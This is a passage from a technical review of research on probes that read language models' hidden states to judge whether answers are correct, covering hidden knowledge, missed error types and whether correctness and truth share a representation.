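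One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's answers include two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, among them "BMW" and "BMW Group". That makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Answer probability ranks three of the pairs correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight. But the probe scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group", at 0.080 to 0.065. The example is also a weak illustration of hidden knowledge, because ranking answers that contain a word from the question above the others would get all eight pairs right too.

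Overall, the probe's average K was higher than that of every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative advantage over the best external method averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, so even without a probe, these models could recognise right answers that they were unlikely to write.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of all the questions, none was right but the probe still ranked the reference answer, once added, above every wrong one. Counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1% lowers this to 7.2%.

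The added answers could have introduced the same problem as the reference programs in the code experiments, since their wording comes from a database and not from the model. Gekhman and colleagues kept only training questions on which the model's answer matched the database's exactly, so every right answer in training had the database's wording, and the probe could have learned to prefer it. The probe could not have succeeded by preferring likely answers, since the added ones were very unlikely. Another weakness is that the probe learned from labelled examples while the external methods had no training. A text-only classifier trained on the same examples would have shown how much of the ranking depends on the hidden states.

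Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%. If the models had written the reference answer at least once for every question, the probe's choices would have been right 32.0% of the time.

### Is there an equivalent for math or code?

No published study appears to have applied this design to math or code, where it would be harder to do. An added answer is harder to tell apart from the model's own when it is short, like an author's name or a record label. A correct proof or program by another author looks different from the model's own attempts, as Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out for reference programs. Adding only the final number avoids this problem, but then the model would have to recognise the answer without any working.

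For math, the evidence comes from recovering right answers from wrong attempts. Sun and colleagues recovered the right digit in most of Gemma 2 2B's failed additions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites work by Mehrafarin and colleagues that used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. In that work, states from a chain of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer could still lead to the right one. The 2026 study derives directions from chains of reasoning and uses them to rotate one hidden state per question. The model then answers directly, and is right more often than the chains the directions came from.

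These interventions show that hidden states contain information that a model can use to produce the right answer. But the model keeps computing after the intervention, so it may work out the answer from partial results instead of retrieving one it already had. Neither experiment tests whether the hidden states rank the right answer above wrong answers.

For logic, Villuri and colleagues examined the 82 problems on which Qwen3-4B gave a wrong verdict. A probe trained on other forms of argument was right on 52 of them (63.4%). Overall, the probe was 95.0% accurate and the model 93.2%, which implies that the probe also got about 30 problems wrong that the model got right. So the hidden states contain some information that the model's verdicts did not reflect, but new mistakes offset most of the corrections.

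### A probe on another model's hidden states

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has privileged information about its own success. They trained two probes to predict which questions a target model would answer correctly. One probe used the target's hidden states at the end of the question, and the other used the hidden states of a different model given the same question. If the target has privileged information, the first probe should do better. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with a text-embedding model as another comparison. Three datasets tested factual recall, and GSM1K and MATH tested math.

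Across all questions, probes on a model's own hidden states had almost no advantage. On factual questions, only the probe on Gemma's own states did better, by about 0.02 AUROC. But Gemma's hidden states were also the best for predicting whether the other two models would answer correctly, so they apparently represent questions better in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this comparison could hide privileged information. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math questions. Hidden states that can be used to predict Gemma's success can therefore usually be used to predict Llama's as well. To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

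On these questions, the probe on the model's own states did better at factual recall than the probe on another model's states in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which is consistent with the model retrieving facts from its weights. In math, there was no such advantage at any depth. On GSM1K, probes on another model's states usually did better, though each comparison had only 142 to 216 questions. Adding Qwen3-32B gave broadly similar results.

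The signal on factual questions is real but weak. When Ashuach and colleagues included Qwen3-32B and picked the best layer, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.03 to 0.08 for the three smaller models. The published figures imply that the probes on the models' own states had AUROCs of about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions, not far above chance.

The test also favours probes on the model's own hidden states. Where the two models disagree, any information in the other model's hidden states about its own success is misleading, which lowers the rival probe's score. The advantage on facts is therefore partly due to the test. For math, the same bias strengthens the negative result, because the probe on the model's own states did not outperform its rival even with this help.

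One explanation is that success in math depends mostly on the problem, whereas success in recall depends on what the model happened to learn. Ashuach and colleagues found some support for this when they gave the models only the names and nouns from each question. Probes on those inputs kept about three quarters of their above-chance performance on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" reveal the topic, but fell to chance on GSM1K, where the structure of the problem matters.

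Their experiment covers only predictions made before the model answers, and it does not include code. Some programming tasks might be closer to factual recall, for instance when success depends on whether the model has learned how a particular library works.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It trains one language model to predict the correctness of many others from their past results. This predictor does as well on other models as on itself, and it beats models trained to predict only their own correctness.

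### What stands for math and code

Once a model has answered, a classifier that sees only text can use the answer as well as the question. Villuri and colleagues had small models write logical conclusions and compared probes on their hidden states with a classifier that used ten visible features, such as length and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under strict labels. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text. Labelling conclusions by keyword overlap, instead of having two strong language models judge them, made the probes look better than they were, because keyword labels depend partly on the wording.

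Other text readers have done about as well as probes, or slightly worse. Kirin's text classifiers matched the probe when choosing between two early attempts at a logic question, and the text baselines of Subhnil and colleagues scored 0.77 to 0.78 against 0.81 for their probe. When Kirin ranked finished answers, surface features such as length and token confidence picked the right one about as well as the hidden states did. These results give no good reason to think that a model's hidden states contain information about whether its math is correct that a comparable reader couldn't get from the text.

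The evidence that probes beat token confidence is strongest in math, but it comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the probe's lead varies widely. The lead over stated confidence is larger on the math problems of Orgad and colleagues, but it nearly vanished in the logic task when Villuri and colleagues used the YES/NO margin of models with at least 4 billion parameters. It may also nearly vanish on math solutions by larger models. A fair test would also fit the cut-off and try several prompts, because a badly worded question makes stated confidence look worse than it could be.

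For code, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues found a direction in hidden states that predicted correctness better than likelihood or stated confidence, though authorship may account for some of the improvement. No one has compared a probe on a code model's own hidden states with a probe on another model's hidden states for the same programs. If hidden states favoured correct programs that a model rarely writes, using the direction to rank the model's own attempts should raise the pass rate. On BigCodeBench, however, the direction learned from that benchmark did worse than a random pick for every model.

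## Which wrong answers do probes miss?

Correctness probes are weakest on errors that a model makes consistently, and on errors that come from the same process as its right answers. A single AUROC can hide this because it averages over every kind of error. If a share πₖ of the wrong answers belongs to kind k, then

AUROC = Σₖ πₖ · AUROCₖ,

where AUROCₖ compares the right answers with only the wrong answers of kind k. Suppose 90% of a model's errors are scattered guesses, on which a probe has an AUROC of 0.95, and the other 10% are firm misconceptions, on which it has 0.50. The overall AUROC is 0.905, although the probe can't tell the misconceptions from right answers at all.

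### Errors the model repeats

Firm misconceptions matter most to someone who can't check the answer. That person can ask the same question several times, and if the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the agreement looks like evidence that the answer is right.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same as the wrong answer the model gives without random sampling. They counted such errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors were a larger share of their mistakes.

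They also trained separate probes on the two kinds of error for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When the training and test questions came from the same collection, the probes had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. A detector that measures disagreement between sampled answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Its drop is partly a result of how the researchers selected the self-consistent errors, which was by agreement between answers. The probes' smaller drop is more informative, and it fits an earlier finding by Orgad and colleagues that probes did worst at recognising questions on which a model keeps repeating one wrong answer.

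Different models tend to have different misconceptions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's hidden states. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on the science questions, the probe on its own states had an AUROC of 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B's states had 0.874, and the two combined had 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5 72B, the best combination gave the smaller model's own probe no weight. A much larger model may know more of the answers, so this method helps least where no stronger model is available.

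Repeated errors can also pass a test that doesn't use hidden states. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) extracts a program from a model's written reasoning, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the program predicts the model's new answer. Suppose the school problem about Adam's class now gives Adam 60 points, and the model again reads "30% more" as "30 more". Both the program and the model then conclude that the class is 10 points short of 400, so the wrong reasoning passes. In the study's experiment, 95 of 579 wrong solutions (16.4%) passed the test.

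### Three ways a solution can fail

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors in long mathematical solutions by whether the model could still have recovered. The researchers tested the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 35,854 hard problems. Each model wrote at least four solutions per problem, 144,000 in total. The researchers divided every solution into steps of at least 400 tokens.

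To find out whether a wrong solution was recoverable at a given step, they kept the text up to that step and had the model continue from there 8 or 16 times. The share of these continuations that reach a right answer is the success rate p̂ₜ at step t, and step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. They then computed the best success rate still to come,

V*ₜ = max p̂ₛ over all s ≥ t,

and counted the solution as unrecoverable once V*ₜ fell to 0.1 or below. With a threshold of 0.1, one success in 16 continuations doesn't make a step recoverable, but one in 8 does.

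Suppose a model has to simplify an expression that contains −(x − 3). The rates below are invented, with 8 continuations after each step.

| Step | What the model writes | Success rate | Best rate still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1 | Sets up the equation | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| 2 | Starts on a clumsy method | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | Switches to a better one | 0.750 | 0.750 |
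| 4 | Expands −(x − 3) as −x − 3 | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| 5 | Begins to check the expansion | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 6 | Drops the check and solves the wrong equation | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 7 | States the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The failing step is step 6, the first step from which the rate stays at 0.1 or below. The sign error at step 4 doesn't count because one continuation from step 5 caught it. The label is fragile, because if that one continuation had failed, the failing step would be step 4.

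Subhnil and colleagues call a wrong solution a capability gap if it is unrecoverable from step 0, meaning its success rate never exceeds 0.1. The invented solution was recoverable until a single step made it unrecoverable. They call this a PIT, and this section calls it a single-step failure. A near miss stays recoverable at every step they tested but still ends in a wrong answer. The invented solution would be a near miss if 2 of the 8 continuations from step 7 had given the right answer.

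The model may be able to solve some of the "capability gap" problems if it can reason for longer. The researchers cut off each continuation after 4,096 tokens, while the original solutions could have up to 16,000.

### What the correctness probe misses

The researchers' main probe is a small transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters, trained to predict whether the final answer is right. For each step, it reads one token's hidden states from layers 23 and 24. On new problems, it had an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models, and its probabilities were well calibrated. A text baseline, which used eleven features such as the number of sentences and how often the model checks or backtracks, had an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's AUROC was higher by about 0.04, a statistically clear difference but less than the 0.05 that the researchers had required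 in advance as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states. When they controlled for solution length, rated difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

The table shows what share of wrong solutions were of each type and what share of each type the probe missed. A miss means the probe gave the final answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Failure type | Share of errors, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of errors, 8B | Missed, 8B |
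|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 72% | 53% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | 39% | 71% | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 49% | 9% | 47% |

These rates are high partly because of the cut-off. Qwen3-8B solved about 83% of the problems it attempted, so a calibrated probe gives most solutions a score above 0.5, including many wrong ones. A stricter cut-off would catch more errors but also reject more right answers. The types still differ when their scores are compared without any cut-off. For the 8B model, a randomly chosen single-step failure scored higher than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time, so the probe tended to be more confident in the solutions that were beyond recovery.

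Differences in length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best success rate available from step 0 explain only part of this. With those held fixed, the probe for the 8B model was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a single-step failure than a near miss. For the 4B model, the gap was 3.7 points, below the 8 points that the researchers had set as the smallest difference worth counting.

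A second probe with the same architecture and input hidden states reversed the order. For wrong solutions, it was trained to predict the success rate at each step instead of the final result. At the final step, it scored a single-step failure above a near miss only 40% of the time for the 8B model and 36% for the 4B model. Subhnil and colleagues think the new target produced this order, because a near miss has a success rate above 0.1 at the last step they tested and a single-step failure doesn't. They can't be sure, since the two probes also differ in their training schedule and in whether each step can draw on later ones. The second probe's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was also about 0.025 lower.

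The first probe's results therefore don't prove that single-step failures look like right answers in the hidden states. The probe was trained only on whether each answer was right, so its training didn't reward separating one kind of failure from another.

### Finding the failing step

A probe that located the failing step would let software return to the step before it and try again. This is harder than it sounds, because a simple rule already does fairly well. Single-step failures usually happen late, at a median of 70% of the way through the solution for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The length rule predicts the failing step as

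t = round(f · (L − 1)),

where L is the number of steps and f is a fraction fitted on other problems. It doesn't use the content of the solution at all.

For the 4B model, the researchers trained a probe on the labelled failing steps and tested it on 2,289 single-step failures from new problems. The probe picked a step within two steps of the labelled one 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and it did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five of these probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one way of weighting the training data, but the gain under the other was not clearly different from zero. For the 8B model, the only probe they tried was right 42.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

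Two flaws in the experiment may account for part of this failure. The researchers stored some token positions incorrectly, so in about half of the solutions the hidden state for the final step came from an earlier step. This error also affects the correctness probe, so its score of 0.81 may understate what such a probe could achieve. The labels are also noisy because they depend on so few continuations, which Subhnil and colleagues consider the more serious problem.

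### Wrong answers built on strong associations

Studies of factual questions divide errors by how the model arrives at them. Some errors come from a real association that doesn't answer the question. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama lived and worked in Chicago for years. Other errors are guesses, as when a model names a city for someone it has no information about.

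Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated the two kinds of error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning that it depended heavily on the name. They called the rest unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

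The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from right answers with Llama. The first three rows are trained probes, and the last two are single numbers that need no training.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
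| Token confidence | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A person's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. This suggests that much of the probes' success on those errors comes from recognising obscure people. For the most popular people, 52% of Llama's answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For the least popular, 94% of its answers were unassociated errors. Associated errors are therefore concentrated among the well-known people that users are likely to ask about.

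Training the model to refuse also worked poorly on associated errors. After Llama learned to refuse on unassociated errors, it refused on 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated errors, about the same as on questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training it directly on associated errors raised its refusal rate on them only to 33%.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored associations, rather than whether the answer is true. Part of the overlap comes from how they defined the categories, because they chose associated errors that depend on the name as strongly as right answers do. But they also altered the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which they hadn't used in the definition, and found that right answers and associated errors depended on these in similar ways. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the overlap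 isn't complete.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such associations by training small models on biographies of invented people. Each surname determined an attribute, such as birthplace, with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ rose from 0 towards 1, a linear probe and several confidence measures all got much worse at detecting false answers about people missing from the training data. Only ρ changed, so the association must have caused the decline. The decline also appeared when the researchers trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters on the same biographies.

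For real questions, Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly a question's subject is associated with the model's answer. They divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. On gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, every detector got worse as this overlap rose, and most were barely above chance on the fifth of questions with the highest overlap. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, since high-overlap questions may differ in other ways.

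### Where a probe's signal comes from

The signal a probe uses may come from the question or from the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four collections of factual questions. They blocked all later tokens from attending to the important words in a question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?", and checked whether the probe's prediction about the answer changed. If it did, they called the signal question-anchored, because it depends on information flowing from the question. If not, they called it answer-anchored.

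Two further tests supported the division. Replacing the important words in the question with those from another question changed the probe's prediction much more often for question-anchored cases than for answer-anchored ones. Deleting the question, so that the model processed only its own answer, hardly affected predictions for the answer-anchored cases. For these, the probe must be using something in the answer itself, perhaps how plausible it sounds.

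Question-anchored cases were more common for popular subjects, and the model was right more often in them. That link to accuracy could be partly an artefact. If blocking the question made a probe more likely to label answers "wrong", only answers it had first labelled "right" would switch labels and count as question-anchored. The word-replacement test is less open to this objection because it included only right answers.

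To improve detection, Luo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of case and a classifier that weights the two probes' predictions. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.92 on PopQA, a collection that includes many obscure subjects, and from 0.70 to 0.75 on questions typed into Google. Adjusting the model's attention from the answer to the question did better, reaching 0.94 and 0.79. These figures cover all errors together, so they don't show whether the methods catch more of the associated errors.

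### Is it the same weakness?

The studies of factual errors suggest that probes mostly miss errors produced by the same process that produces right answers, but no experiment has tested this directly. Question-anchored signals are most common for well-known subjects, which also have the most associated errors. If a probe has learned that a strong flow of information from the question usually means a right answer, it will tend to accept "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. A direct test would sort the same wrong answers by both methods and check whether the associated errors that probes accept are mainly question-anchored.

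The inference is less direct for mathematics. After a sign error, a model may carry out the remaining algebra correctly, so the end of the solution could resemble the end of a right one. That would explain why single-step failures score higher than near misses, in which the model may still be uncertain. But Subhnil and colleagues didn't examine how the errors arise or report whether failed continuations of the same solution agree on one wrong answer. The probe also missed capability gaps about as often as single-step failures, and some of the capability gaps may be scattered guesses.

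The weakness may be hard to remove for factual questions. Cheang and colleagues' probes did poorly on associated errors even after training on 1,000 of them, so better labels alone may not help. In the mathematical experiment, the second probe ranked single-step failures below near misses, but the researchers had changed several parts of its training at once, so the result doesn't show that new labels alone would be enough. Neither experiment shows whether the model would endorse the missed errors if asked.

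## Is the correctness of a model's answer the same feature as the truth of a statement?

The correctness of a model's answer and the truth of a statement are probably overlapping but distinct features. A probe trained only on true and false statements can help identify a model's correct answers, but it also accepts many wrong ones, and it fails when a model abandons a correct answer to agree with a user. If the two were a single feature, researchers could train a probe on simple statements that anyone can check and apply it to long solutions that few people can check. Most studies cover either statements the model reads or answers it writes, not both, so there is little direct evidence.

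### Three possibilities

A model's hidden states could contain one general truth feature, which would represent both the truth of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the correctness of the model's own solution to a word problem. Truth and correctness could also share only part of their representation, with each kind of task adding parts of its own. Or they could be separate features, each with its own direction.

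The table shows the results expected under each possibility when researchers train one probe on statements and another on the model's answers, then test each probe on the other's data. For the last column, they remove from the hidden states every direction that separates true statements from false ones, and then train a new probe on the answers.

| Possibility | Statement probe tested on answers | Answer probe tested on statements | New answer probe after the removal |
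|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Nearly as good as a probe trained on answers | Nearly as good as a probe trained on statements | Chance |
| Shared part plus specific parts | Above chance, but worse than a probe trained on answers | Above chance, but worse than a probe trained on statements | Weaker, but above chance |
| Separate features | Chance | Chance | Unchanged |

These predictions assume that nothing else connects the two kinds of data. A probe that detects how familiar a claim is could score above chance on both, since true statements and right answers tend to be more familiar. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) requires, at minimum, that a truth direction have an AUROC above 0.5 for objective correctness, and a familiarity probe could meet that requirement too.

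A probe trained on both statements and answers can classify both correctly even if truth and correctness are separate features. For example, hidden states could have two dimensions, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0), right answers at (0, 1) and wrong ones at (0, −1). A probe with the direction (1, 1) would classify every example correctly. A probe trained on statements alone would have the direction (1, 0) and give every answer a score of 0. Testing for a shared feature therefore requires evaluating a probe on a kind of data absent from its training.

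### Answers the model wrote

Azizian and colleagues probed Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using only answers that each model had written itself. They used seven datasets: general questions (Natural Questions and SimpleQA), questions with a passage to read (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ) and math problems (GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP). For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer and tested it on the other six.

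Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA also worked on answers from the other two. They did not transfer well between these datasets and the biology and math ones, and most other combinations also lost much of their AUROC. When Azizian and colleagues plotted the hidden states, the points clustered mainly by dataset and only secondarily by whether the answer was right.

A broader mix of training questions didn't help. A probe trained on six collections did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, whichever one they left out. Replacing the linear probe with 16 small neural networks, and a module that chose among them, made no difference. They also restricted the probe for the seventh collection to weighted sums of the other six,

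θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆,

and fitted the weights α on answers from the seventh. This still fell short of an unrestricted probe, so at least part of the direction for each collection is missing from the others.

These results are evidence against a single feature for the correctness of all answers. A shared part could still exist, because a probe using only that part would do worse than one that also uses the dataset-specific parts. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as the separate probes. Adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well as joint training, as expected if their directions interfere little with one another.

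Six collections may also be too few to find a shared part. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, was close to chance on some other datasets. But the same study got robust transfer by training on more than 40 datasets, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) notes. Math and facts aren't always separate either, since the trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also worked on bare arithmetic, though not on word problems.

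Probes become much less reliable on new kinds of questions. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a collection absent from training. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious way of setting the cut-off lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

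### Why the angle between two probes can mislead

Azizian and colleagues also compared the directions themselves. The cosine of two directions a and b,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖),

is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. It was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, and below 0.5 for most pairs. The researchers describe the directions as largely orthogonal and regard this as the cause of the poor transfer. But the cosine accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC the probes lost.

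The cosine treats every direction in the hidden state alike, but hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose a hidden state consists of two uncorrelated numbers, x with variance 9 and y with variance 1. Probes with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their scores, x + y and x − y, have a covariance of 9 − 1 = 8 and a variance of 10 each, so they correlate at 8/10 = 0.8. Conversely, the directions (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a cosine of 0.8, but their scores are uncorrelated because the covariance is −9 + 9 = 0.

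Ying and colleagues correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine,

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)),

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. In the example, Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) get 8/(√10 · √10) = 0.8. This equals the correlation calculated above because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data.

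Ying and colleagues found that the correction makes a large difference in Llama 3.3 70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers but vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, even pairs that transferred almost perfectly. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. Across all pairs, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), while the plain cosine explained 56%.

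An R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks because Ying and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on their own kind of data, so any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with theirs must also rank that data well. The relationship also held in simulations without a language model, with an R² of at least 0.95. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore measures how far two probes agree but doesn't explain why they agree.

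The scores of two probes can correlate because of something unrelated to correctness. In the example, let x be the length of the answer and y be 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The two probes' scores still correlate at 0.8. But if length follows a normal distribution, the AUROC is about 0.68 for (1, 1) and 0.32 for (1, −1), which tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

Noise also lowers the plain cosine. If two estimated directions are each the same true direction plus independent noise as long as that direction, their cosine is about 0.5. If the noise is three times as long as the true direction, the cosine is about 0.1.

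Both problems affect how to interpret *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026). Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues gave five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters a question followed by one of its answer options, and took the hidden state at the last token. Their direction is the average difference between the states for the right and wrong options over 50 questions. Subtracting the wrong options is necessary. When they subtracted the state for a blank answer instead, the direction mainly captured whether an answer was present, and for three small models it was less accurate than the options' token probabilities at identifying the right option.

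Armstrong and colleagues computed directions for school science questions (ARC), biology questions from the MMLU exam, and TruthfulQA. Most cosines between these directions were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. They conclude that models represent different notions of correctness in independent subspaces. Some of their transfer results support this. Compared with token probability, the science direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points in the three smallest models, while TruthfulQA's own direction raised it by 38 to 45 points. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, the science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

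Biology was an exception in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points even though all the cosines were below 0.16. Biology's own direction didn't raise it at all. Armstrong and colleagues think the biology direction was poor because it came from only 10 to 30 examples, some of them borderline. If so, noise in that direction would also explain its low cosine with the science direction.

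*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a similar result for answers the model wrote itself. The study trained one probe on trivia questions and another on judgements of how two sentences relate, each to predict which wrong answers the model could correct. The two probes' directions had a cosine of only 0.069, but each probe scored above chance on the other's task, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.72. A low cosine alone is therefore poor evidence that two features are separate.

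### Statements the model reads

The evidence for a shared part is much better when the model only reads statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a wording-only classifier trained on the same data. After training on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than"), the wording classifier was 49% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models were each 97% accurate. Number comparisons and translations have almost no words in common, so the probes must have used something more general than wording.

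Probes trained only on "larger than" statements did worse. On "smaller than" statements, they were 7% accurate for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate for the larger model. The smaller model's probe had probably learned to detect whether the first number is larger, which makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false.

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of statements, covering definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. For all but ethics, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and false counterparts, and the researchers inserted each into a conversation as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact. Llama 3.3 70B thus processed the claims where its own answers would appear, although another model had written them. A probe trained on any one type of statement worked well on the other four.

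They then looked in the same hidden states for directions shared across domains and directions specific to one domain. They trained a probe on all their domains together, including several kinds of lying, removed its direction from the hidden states, and trained another, until they had five probes. The first was at least 85% accurate on every domain. Next, they removed further directions that only some domains shared, and trained probes on single domains. These probes were accurate on their own domain but near chance on the others, which is good evidence that the hidden states also contain domain-specific directions.

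The general directions are harder to interpret because a joint probe can add up separate features, as in the two-number example. The transfer between the five types of statement doesn't have this problem, since each of those probes was trained on only one type.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions influence what a model answers. They added each direction to the computation of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and asked it 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how the intervention changed

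log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer),

where the wrong answer was the right answer to a different question of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In terms of odds, the right answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one in the first case and 7% less likely in the second.

The changes were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and minimal where it favoured the wrong one, so steering reinforced right answers more than it corrected wrong ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output. They also point out that the test questions were factual, which suits directions that come from factual data.

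The direction a probe finds for truth depends on the layer and the type of statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on six tasks about cities and three of arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. From the middle layers onwards, they ranked them correctly. Probes could detect the truth of arithmetic statements only in later layers.

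Difficulty limited transfer more than subject did. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements, so arithmetic and facts overlap at that layer. The same probe was much worse on equations with two or three operations, and a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. This may help explain why Azizian and colleagues found math isolated from facts, because GSM8K solutions take several steps and only the one-step equations transferred well in Poulis and colleagues' experiments.

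Poulis and colleagues then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For the simple city statements, the resulting direction was almost orthogonal to the one found without the question. They measured this with the plain cosine, but their transfer tests also support the conclusion that the directions differ. Probes trained without the question lost accuracy when it was present, sharply at some layers for simple facts and at every layer they examined for counting. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions.

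The question also made probes transfer better between tasks. With it, the probe for one-step equations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the simple city statements, and the probe for two-step equations had 0.96. This may be because the tasks share the model's own judgement of whether something is correct, which the question prompts it to form.

### From statements to the model's own answers

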